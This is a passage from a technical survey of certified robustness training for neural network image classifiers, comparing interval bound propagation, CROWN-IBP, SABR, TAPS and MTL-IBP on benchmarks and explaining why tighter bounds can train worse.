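IBP omits the backward pass. In the example, the first unit's input has centre 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 and radius 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and the second's has centre 0.7 and radius 0.2. After the ReLUs, the outputs lie in [0, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.9]. The upper bound on the margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP also certifies the image. The bound is loose because the outputs cannot be 0.4 and 0.5 together, which would need $x_1$ to be both 0.6 and 0.4. This looseness matters more as the ball grows. IBP certifies this image for ε below 0.12 and the linear bound for ε below about 0.158, while the network is robust for ε below 0.2.

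*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal et al.) showed that the loose interval bound can train better networks than the linear bound. It also trains much faster. On the paper's smallest MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD training and two minutes with a faster, randomized version of Wong and Kolter's method.

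Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound slightly by merging the last layer with the comparison of classes. If a hidden unit adds the same amount to two scores, it cannot change which is higher, but bounding the scores separately counts the unit's uncertainty twice. Subtracting one class's weights from the other's before computing the bound, as the margin $v$ does above, cancels that uncertainty.

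The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at the worst scores within the interval bounds. Training starts with all the weight on the ordinary loss and ε at zero. The weight on the worst-case loss and the value of ε then increase gradually, until the two losses have equal weight and ε reaches its target. The target can exceed the ε used for testing. For example, the network that did best when tested at ε = 0.1 was trained with a target of 0.2.

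Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in ε necessary. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) kept ε fixed while training networks with one hidden layer to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart. At ε = 0.04, the IBP training error remained far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units, and at larger values training got stuck at random guessing. Similarly, some of Wong and Kolter's runs with the linear bound failed to converge at ε = 0.1, but all of these succeeded when ε started at 0.05 and rose over the first half of training.

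The interval bound was close to exact on the resulting networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, and an exact solver lowered it only to 8.05%. At ε = 0.1, the solver lowered it from 2.92% to 2.23%. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where the solver lowered the certified error from 55.88% to 49.98%. Wong and Kolter's method still gave better networks than IBP in that setting.

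### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear bound only for the output, so it needs one backward pass from the output instead of one for every hidden unit. In the two-unit example it gives the linear bound of −0.23, because intervals are exact for the first layer. Later work bounded the loss directly, which removed the need for a separate pass for each class.

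The original method starts training with the CROWN-IBP bound and moves gradually to pure IBP as ε rises, so the tighter bound mainly stabilizes early training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reverses this order by taking a convolutional network trained with IBP and training it further with a smoothed loss based on a full linear bound. This raised both clean and certified accuracy, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3 the result was close to that of MTL-IBP, one of the strongest current methods.

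### Losses that no longer bound the error

Three newer methods train with intervals but deliberately underestimate the interval loss, so the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They rely on a stronger verifier to certify the network after training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) describes and compares all three.

SABR runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP only to a small box near the point the attack finds. In the two-unit example at ε = 0.15, IBP on the full ball gives 0.15 and fails to certify the image. The attack lowers $x_2$ to 0.05 and leaves $x_1$ at 0.5, since changing $x_1$ has no effect there. A box with 0.4 times the original radius, shifted inwards just enough to fit inside the original ball, covers $x_1$ from 0.44 to 0.56 and $x_2$ from 0.05 to 0.17. IBP on this box gives −0.03. This bound is proven only for the small box,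 but it is closer to the true maximum of −0.15, so the loss constrains the weights less.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, which overestimates it. In CTBench, the best weight on the IBP loss for CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

TAPS splits the network in two. IBP computes a box of possible values at the split, and PGD then searches that box for the values that produce the worst output from the second part. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each class, which makes it slow.

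These three losses don't protect against weak attacks as an upper bound does, so only verification after training can show whether the network is robust. The table shows how much the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 depend on the verifier. All figures are percentages of test images. MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that considers several neurons together, ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training | Certified by IBP | By CROWN-IBP | With MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
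|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, although the interval bound in its training loss certifies almost no images. Branch and bound succeeds because few of the network's units can switch between active and inactive. Mao and colleagues estimate the share at 1.5% to 3.4%, compared with about 60% in the SDP-trained network, which was slow to verify. Certifying the MTL-IBP network on the test set still took 75 hours, about twice as long as for the IBP network.

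### Results in CTBench

Earlier papers compared methods that differed in training schedule, verifier and amount of tuning. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the methods, corrected errors in how the networks normalize their activations, and tuned each method separately. All networks use CNN7, which has seven convolutional and fully connected layers. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The strongest verifier used was MN-BaB.

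| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
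| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The choice of method hardly matters on MNIST. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at ε = 0.1, one from each of these five methods and one from a combination of TAPS and SABR. All six were certified on the same 9,743 of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed on the same 93. If the networks failed independently, almost no image would have caused all six to fail, so some images seem to be hard for every method.

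The PGD-trained network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 kept 98.97% accuracy under strong attacks, more than any of the certified networks, but its certified accuracy with MN-BaB is reported as ≈0. That figure is based on only ten images. MN-BaB failed to certify each of them within 1,000 seconds, and Mao and colleagues stopped there. A verifier that could certify 26% of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 5% of the time. The result also depends on the network and the verifier. Dathathri and colleagues' SDP solver certified 87.8% of images at the same ε on a much smaller, adversarially trained convolutional network.

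At a perturbation radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of these methods certify about 64% of images, compared with 46% to 47% for the semidefinite approaches described earlier. However, the Lipschitz layers among the semidefinite approaches are designed for ℓ2 perturbations.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Certified training lowers clean accuracy slightly on MNIST and much more on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Compared with ordinary training, the MTL-IBP networks in the table lose 0.3 percentage points on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 12 on TinyImageNet and 37 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD-trained networks, which are trained only to resist attacks, lose under 3 points at 2/255 and about 13 at 8/255, so most of the loss comes from making the network certifiable.

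At 8/255, this loss of accuracy allows a proof of robustness but hardly improves robustness to known attacks. The SABR network keeps 36.11% accuracy under attack, compared with 35.93% for the PGD-trained network and 42.48% for a newer form of adversarial training in the same benchmark. Gowal and colleagues' network for ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, is a more extreme case. Its clean error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training, and its certified error at 1/255 was 93.87%.

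### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the size of SABR's box or the weight on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP. A published result reflects one choice of these settings, so two methods may look different only because their developers chose different trade-offs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

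Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to try 300 configurations for each method and benchmark, estimating certified accuracy with quick incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN on networks from the resulting Pareto front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image (300 for MNIST). For each method, the table gives the listed configuration with the higher certified accuracy, again with clean accuracy first. They did not test TAPS, or MNIST at ε = 0.1.

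| Training | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.52 / 94.00 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 / 93.25 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 98.75 / 93.55 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.66 / 93.73 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

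Better tuning changed some of the rankings. In CTBench, MTL-IBP beat SABR on both clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the new search, one SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, so SABR is the better choice when clean accuracy matters more. On TinyImageNet, SABR's certified accuracy rose by almost eight points, more than the gap by which it had trailed MTL-IBP in CTBench.

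The newer methods have brought little progress for larger perturbations. On MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well-tuned IBP certifies as many images as any of them, though on CIFAR-10 it does so with lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of less than half a point as insignificant, because retraining with a new random seed can change a result by that much.

Most of these figures are probably too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's common practice of tuning on the test set, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every new front was worse than the original. Training on fewer images could explain some of the drop.

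### The SDP-trained network beside the others

The next table compares MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The times per step are averages calculated from total training times, which were measured on different graphics cards and with different batch sizes (50 images for Wong and Kolter, 256 for CTBench).

| Training | Architecture | Bound in training | Certified error | Cost per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
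| SDP-trained, 2018 | One fully connected layer of 500 units | Gradient SDP | 35% | Nine largest-eigenvalue problems, 1,285 rows each |
| LP-trained, 2018 | Same | Linear | 26% | About one extra backward pass per wrong class |
| Wong and Kolter | Two convolutional layers, one of 100 units | Linear | 5.82% | 0.15 s |
| Gowal and colleagues | Convolutional | Interval | 2.23% | About 2.3 times ordinary training (smallest network) |
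| IBP, CTBench | CNN7 | Interval | 1.74% | 0.13 s |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | CNN7 | Interval and linear | 1.79% | 0.34 s |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | CNN7 | Interval, mixed with PGD | 1.63% | 0.4 s |
| SABR, CTBench | CNN7 | Interval on a small box | 1.60% | 1.1 s |
| TAPS, CTBench | CNN7 | Interval, then PGD | 1.48% | 2.3 s |

The first three certified errors come from the bound used in training, and the others from an exact or branch-and-bound verifier. The SDP step may need less arithmetic than it seems to. Each Lanczos multiplication takes about as much arithmetic as passing one image forward and backward through the first layer. If each of the nine problems needed 20 multiplications, the total would match the arithmetic for passing about 180 images through that layer, which is less than one CTBench batch. But the multiplications within each problem must run one after another, while a graphics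 card can process a batch in parallel.

Only the SDP-trained and LP-trained networks share an architecture. Their certified errors differ by nine percentage points, but this gap arises because the gradient SDP bound is loose. The ReLU SDP bound gives both networks a certified error of 20%. Keeping the linear bound and switching to a convolutional network lowers the certified error more, from 26% to 5.82%. That network also has more layers, but earlier results for adversarial training suggest that convolution matters more than depth.

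Among convolutional networks, the choice of bound has a small effect at this ε. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with both methods and checked them all with one exact solver. The best certified error was 3.01% with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method and 2.23% with IBP. Even this comparison favours IBP, because it was fast enough to train a larger architecture as well. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that widening CNN7 improved certified accuracy about as much as several years of new training methods.

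An IBP result for the SDP-trained network's exact shape would be more informative, but none seems to be available. *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks* (2022) has the closest result. It used IBP to train narrow, fully connected MNIST networks with five hidden layers, and their certified error at ε = 0.1 averaged about 21%. The comparison is rough because these networks have only about a quarter as many parameters as the SDP-trained network, but the certified error of IBP without convolution was far above 2%.

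## Why a tighter bound can be a worse training objective

Certified training uses interval bounds more than any other kind, even though they are the loosest in common use. This is partly because they are fast to compute, and partly because networks trained with them often reach higher certified accuracy than networks of the same architecture trained with a tighter linear bound. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training.

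Their short proof shows why it is surprising that training on a tighter bound can give a worse result. Suppose bound A certifies every image that bound B certifies, on every network. On the network where B certifies the most images, A certifies at least as many, so the best possible result with A can't be worse than the best with B. If training on A still gives a worse result, then better networks exist but training doesn't find them. The optimizer may get stuck, or the training loss may be lowest on networks other than those with the most certified test images.

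### Five bounds on the same networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained networks on five bounds. The first three were intervals, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's linear bound. The fourth was CROWN-IBP, but they kept its linear final pass throughout training instead of moving gradually to intervals. The fifth, hBox, uses intervals only for units that can switch and tracks all other units exactly. Only hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network.

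Each bound's tightness score is the area under its curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size, measured on one ordinarily trained MNIST network. The table shows this score, then the certified accuracy (in percent) after training on each bound. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. ε is 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

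| Bound | Tightness | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
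| CROWN | 3.36 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | Out of memory |

Interval training has the best result in every column of the table but one, though some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. For the dense MNIST network, the table shows the best of ten random seeds, but interval training averaged 70.7% over the ten, almost the same as CROWN-IBP's single run. On the convolutional MNIST network, the average was 86.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so chance does not explain the gap of about 11 points there.

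These figures use the same bound for training and certification, which could distort the comparison. But in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues certified all their networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, and training with interval bounds still gave the best results under ordinary gradient training. On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, interval training reached 77.2% and CROWN training reached 66.7%.

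Whether a tighter bound trains worse depends on the perturbation size. At ε = 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues certified 89.5% of images on the interval-trained dense MNIST network, 91.6% on the CROWN-trained one and 92.5% on the one trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar reversal on CIFAR-10. Wong and Kolter's method had a lower certified error than intervals at 2/255 (48.5% against 55.4%) but a higher one at 8/255 (73.0% against 71.0%).

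### A bound that jumps

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the training loss. One is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights causes only a tiny change in the bound. CROWN lacks this property because it chooses between two lower lines for each unit that can switch. It uses the flat line at zero if the unit's input range extends further below zero than above, and the line on which output equals input otherwise. This choice keeps the relaxed region small, but the line changes abruptly when the midpoint of the range crosses zero.

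A single unit shows the effect. Let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and $w$ is a trainable bias. The unit's input then ranges from $w - 1$ to $w + 1$. CROWN's lower bound on the output is

$$b(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \le 0,\\ w - 1 & \text{if } w > 0. \end{cases}$$

At $w = 0$ the bound is exact. At $w = 0.001$ it is −0.999, although the true minimum is still zero. Suppose training needs to raise this lower bound and starts at $w = 0.1$, where the bound is −0.9. The slope there is 1, so gradient ascent increases $w$ and raises the bound slowly. Decreasing $w$ to 0 would raise the bound to zero, but the gradient does not reflect this jump.

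CROWN-IBP has the same problem in its final pass. hBox's bound jumps where a unit stops being able to switch. For example, a network that subtracts two identical units of this kind always outputs zero. As $w$ approaches 1, the lower bound approaches −2 because hBox treats the two units' outputs as unrelated. At $w = 1$ both units are always on, hBox tracks them exactly, and the bound jumps to zero.

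Interval bounds are continuous, and so is Wong and Kolter's bound, because its slope $u/(u - l)$ moves smoothly to 0 or 1 as a unit becomes permanently off or on.

### Sensitivity to the weights

Continuity alone can't explain why Wong and Kolter's bound trains badly at large ε, so Jovanović and colleagues also use a property they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ along the gradient and examine the final bound as a function of δ. For intervals and hBox, the bound is piecewise linear, so its degree is 1. For Wong and Kolter's bound, the slope $u/(u - l)$ is already a ratio of two linear functions of δ. Each later layer multiplies such ratios and adds many of them, so the degree grows exponentially with depth.

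With layers of $M$ units and $B$ further blocks after the first hidden layer, the degree can reach $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$. For the dense MNIST network, with $M = 400$ and $B = 3$, this is about 1.4 trillion. CROWN has the same maximum degree, while CROWN-IBP's is about 50 billion. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But the formula gives only the maximum degree and ignores the coefficients, so a bound with a high maximum degree could still be nearly linear over a training step.

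Jovanović and colleagues also looked for jumps directly. At intervals during training, they computed the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction and counted a jump wherever the loss changed over ten times as much between two adjacent points as between the neighbouring ones. hBox had many jumps early in training and fewer later, as its units stopped switching. CROWN then had more jumps than hBox, because a larger share of its units could still switch. Networks trained on either bound finished with few jumps under that bound but still certified poorly. The researchers suggest the damage happened earlier in training.

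### Changing one property at a time

A more controlled test loosened the interval bound on purpose. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU. Another widened it by an amount between zero and ω that followed a sawtooth pattern, rising steadily and then dropping back. The sawtooth version is always at least as tight as the fixed one, but it has jumps. The table gives average certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where $F$ is the number of jumps per unit of distance.

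| Widening ω | Fixed, no jumps | $F = 1$ | $F = 100$ | $F = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 79.9 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 68.0 | 11.3 |

A few jumps did no harm, and the extra tightness helped. With many large jumps, training collapsed to 11.3% accuracy, which a network can reach by giving the same answer for every image. So discontinuity can ruin training on a tighter bound. Steep slopes between the jumps may also have caused the collapse. There, the sawtooth multiplies the slope of each interval end by $1 + ωF$, or about 2,000 in the worst case, which can destabilize training on its own.

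Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the existing bounds with many combinations of upper and lower lines, but none trained better than intervals. For example, fixing CROWN's lower line at "output equals input" removes the jump at the midpoint but creates a new one where the unit turns permanently off.

Lee and colleagues had more success explaining the paradox. They attribute it to the smoothness of the loss, which they trace to $g$, the vector in the linear bound that serves as a relaxed version of the network's gradient. They prove that the loss gradient changes little from step to step if $g$ changes little as the weights change. For intervals, $g$ is always zero, so it never changes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and Kolter's bound began with a much lower training loss than intervals (0.85 versus 1.64), but its loss varied far more along the gradient direction, and its final test error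 was slightly higher.

The paper's method starts from CROWN-IBP and takes one gradient step on the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound. The step tends to set many slopes to zero, which also makes $g$ smoother. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified error was 49.4% at 2/255 and 69.7% at 8/255, both lower than with interval bounds. A variant with every lower slope set to zero was smooth but did worse, and its bound was looser. A tighter bound can therefore help at large ε too, if its loss is smooth enough to optimize.

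### Averaging over random weight changes

Balauca and colleagues keep the tight bound and smooth the loss instead. They replace the loss $L(θ)$ at weights $θ$ by its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal N(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta + \xi).$$

Here $ξ$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added independently to every weight. The average is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, even if $L$ has jumps, as long as $L$ doesn't grow too fast.

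In the one-unit example, the smoothed lower bound has the slope

$$b_\sigma'(w) = \Phi(w/\sigma) - \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi(w/\sigma),$$

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The second term comes from the jump. At $w = 0.1$ with σ = 0.1, the slope is 0.84 − 2.42 = −1.58, so gradient ascent now decreases $w$ and reaches the better side. At $w = 0.3$ the slope is still positive, because the jump is too far away for this much noise to reveal it. More noise reaches further but also erases useful detail. On a small convolutional network, σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum in CROWN's loss, while σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

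Computing the average exactly is impossible for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues approximate it in two ways. Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration (PGPE) draws random changes to the weights in pairs, $ξ$ and $-ξ$, evaluates the loss at both, and moves the weights along each direction in proportion to the difference. PGPE never differentiates the bound, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. Randomized Gradient Smoothing (RGS) computes ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed copies of the network and averages them.

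The next table shows certified accuracy for the small convolutional network, which has only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters.

| Setting | Intervals, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

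With PGPE, CROWN beats interval training in all four settings, partly because PGPE makes interval training worse. At the two larger perturbations, ordinary interval training is still the best of the four methods. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so smoothing was not the only difference between the columns.

RGS scales better. On a convolutional network with 1.25 million parameters, CROWN with RGS certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP on the same architecture. On a smaller version, smoothing raised CROWN from 53.2% to 54.9%. But CROWN already beat interval bounds by almost eight points there without smoothing, so the paradox did not occur in that setting.

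RGS is also weaker evidence than PGPE for the role of jumps. In the one-unit example, averaging the slopes at randomly changed values of $w$ gives only the first term, $Φ(w/σ)$. At $w = 0.1$ this is 0.84, so gradient ascent still moves $w$ in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the loss has jumps. The gains from RGS may come from averaging over local curvature or from the noise acting as regularization.

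Both methods take a lot of computation. PGPE used 256 evaluations per step, which cover only 128 directions among thousands of weights, and some runs took more than a week on eight graphics cards. RGS with two samples doubles the work of CROWN training, which is already slow. At the reported rate, training the smaller network on CIFAR-10 takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one for interval training and just over three for MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues could not run CROWN training on CNN7, the standard benchmark network.

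### Regularization at large perturbations

Interval training keeps its advantage at large ε even when CROWN is smoothed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS certified 25.3% of images when trained from the usual starting weights, while ordinary interval training certified 29.1%. CROWN with RGS certified 29.3% when it started from the interval-trained network. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large perturbations let many more units switch between active and inactive, so the network needs stronger regularization than CROWN provides to remain verifiable.

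*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* supports this idea. It uses a linear approximation of the network to compare the interval bound with the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs. Interval training brings the two closer together, especially for larger perturbations, and this strongly restricts the network. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that networks with less of this regularization tend to certify more images when ε is small. In one benchmark the relationship was perfect. When ε is large, reducing the regularization in the wrong way can lower certified accuracy. The looseness of intervals may therefore help at large ε both because it forces the network to become simpler and because the loss is easy to optimize.

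Recent work is consistent with both causes playing a role but doesn't separate their effects. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 in 2026, the best settings at 2/255 kept a high weight on the tighter bound until the end of training, while at 8/255 a final weight near zero was essential. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, also from 2026, De Palma attributes the success of loose bounds to smoothness and continuity, citing earlier work rather than testing the claim.

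Theory still gives a reason to want tight bounds. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), every convex, piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a ReLU network for which CROWN and the triangle relaxation give exact bounds. Interval bounds cannot do this for all such functions, while relaxations that couple several neurons can do it even when the function is not convex. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that even these relaxations are not exact for every network, but that adding a polynomial number of well-chosen ReLUs can make them exact. They suggest designing training methods for such relaxations.

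### Semidefinite bounds as training objectives

None of these experiments trained on a semidefinite bound. Jovanović and colleagues left out SDPs because these were limited to smaller networks. We can therefore only infer, from the formulas and the few networks trained on SDPs, whether the explanation also applies to semidefinite bounds.

The gradient SDP bound is continuous in the first-layer weights $W$, so discontinuity is not the problem. The bound is proportional to the constant $G$, a quarter of the largest value that $\langle M, P\rangle$ can take. With the output weights $v$ fixed, every entry of $M$ is linear in $W$, so $G$ is a maximum of linear functions of $W$ and is therefore continuous and convex. The dual penalty used in training is also jointly convex in $W$ and the dual variables, because the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is a convex function of its entries. The penalty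 has kinks where the two largest eigenvalues are equal, but it has no jumps, and every local minimum is global.

The full training problem is harder because it isn't convex. The penalty stops being convex once $v$ is trained too, since $M$ contains products of $v$ and $W$, and the classification loss isn't convex in the weights either. But the penalty is still continuous, like an interval bound.

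The bound is loose simply because it ignores the input. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w)$, the bound on the rise in output is ε for every value of $w$. Its slope with respect to $w$ is therefore zero, so the penalty never pushes a unit away from the point where it switches, whereas interval and linear bounds do.

The SDP-trained network of 2018 fits this explanation, because the ReLU SDP bound later certified nearly all of the robustness that the training bound had missed. If a rough loss had kept the optimizer from finding good weights, the network would probably have done poorly under every certificate. The optimizer may still not have found the best weights for its objective.

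The ReLU SDP bound does take the input into account, but its continuity is less certain. The optimum of an SDP is guaranteed to change continuously with the weights under conditions that include strict feasibility, but Ueda and colleagues found that strict feasibility disappears numerically in deep networks. The precomputed ranges for the hidden units could also make the bound jump. Interval ranges change continuously, but the tighter CROWN ranges that Dathathri and colleagues used can jump, so using them in training could make the SDP bound discontinuous too.

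The spheres experiments come closest to a direct test. Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained on the ReLU SDP bound with up to 40 inputs and kept accuracy above 90% for the ℓ2 ball, so the loss was not too rough to optimize there. For the ℓ∞ box, accuracy had collapsed by the time there were five inputs. They attributed this to an imprecise bound, but they did not measure the smoothness of the loss, so a rough loss could also have contributed.

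For image classifiers, the time needed to compute the ReLU SDP bound is an obstacle to training even before smoothness becomes a problem. One pass through MNIST would take almost three years on the machine used in 2018. PGPE could in principle train on such a bound because it needs only the bound's value, but with 256 evaluations per step, one pass would take more than 700 years on that machine. RGS with two samples would take about six years and would also need gradients, which can be obtained from the SDP's dual variables when the solution is unique.
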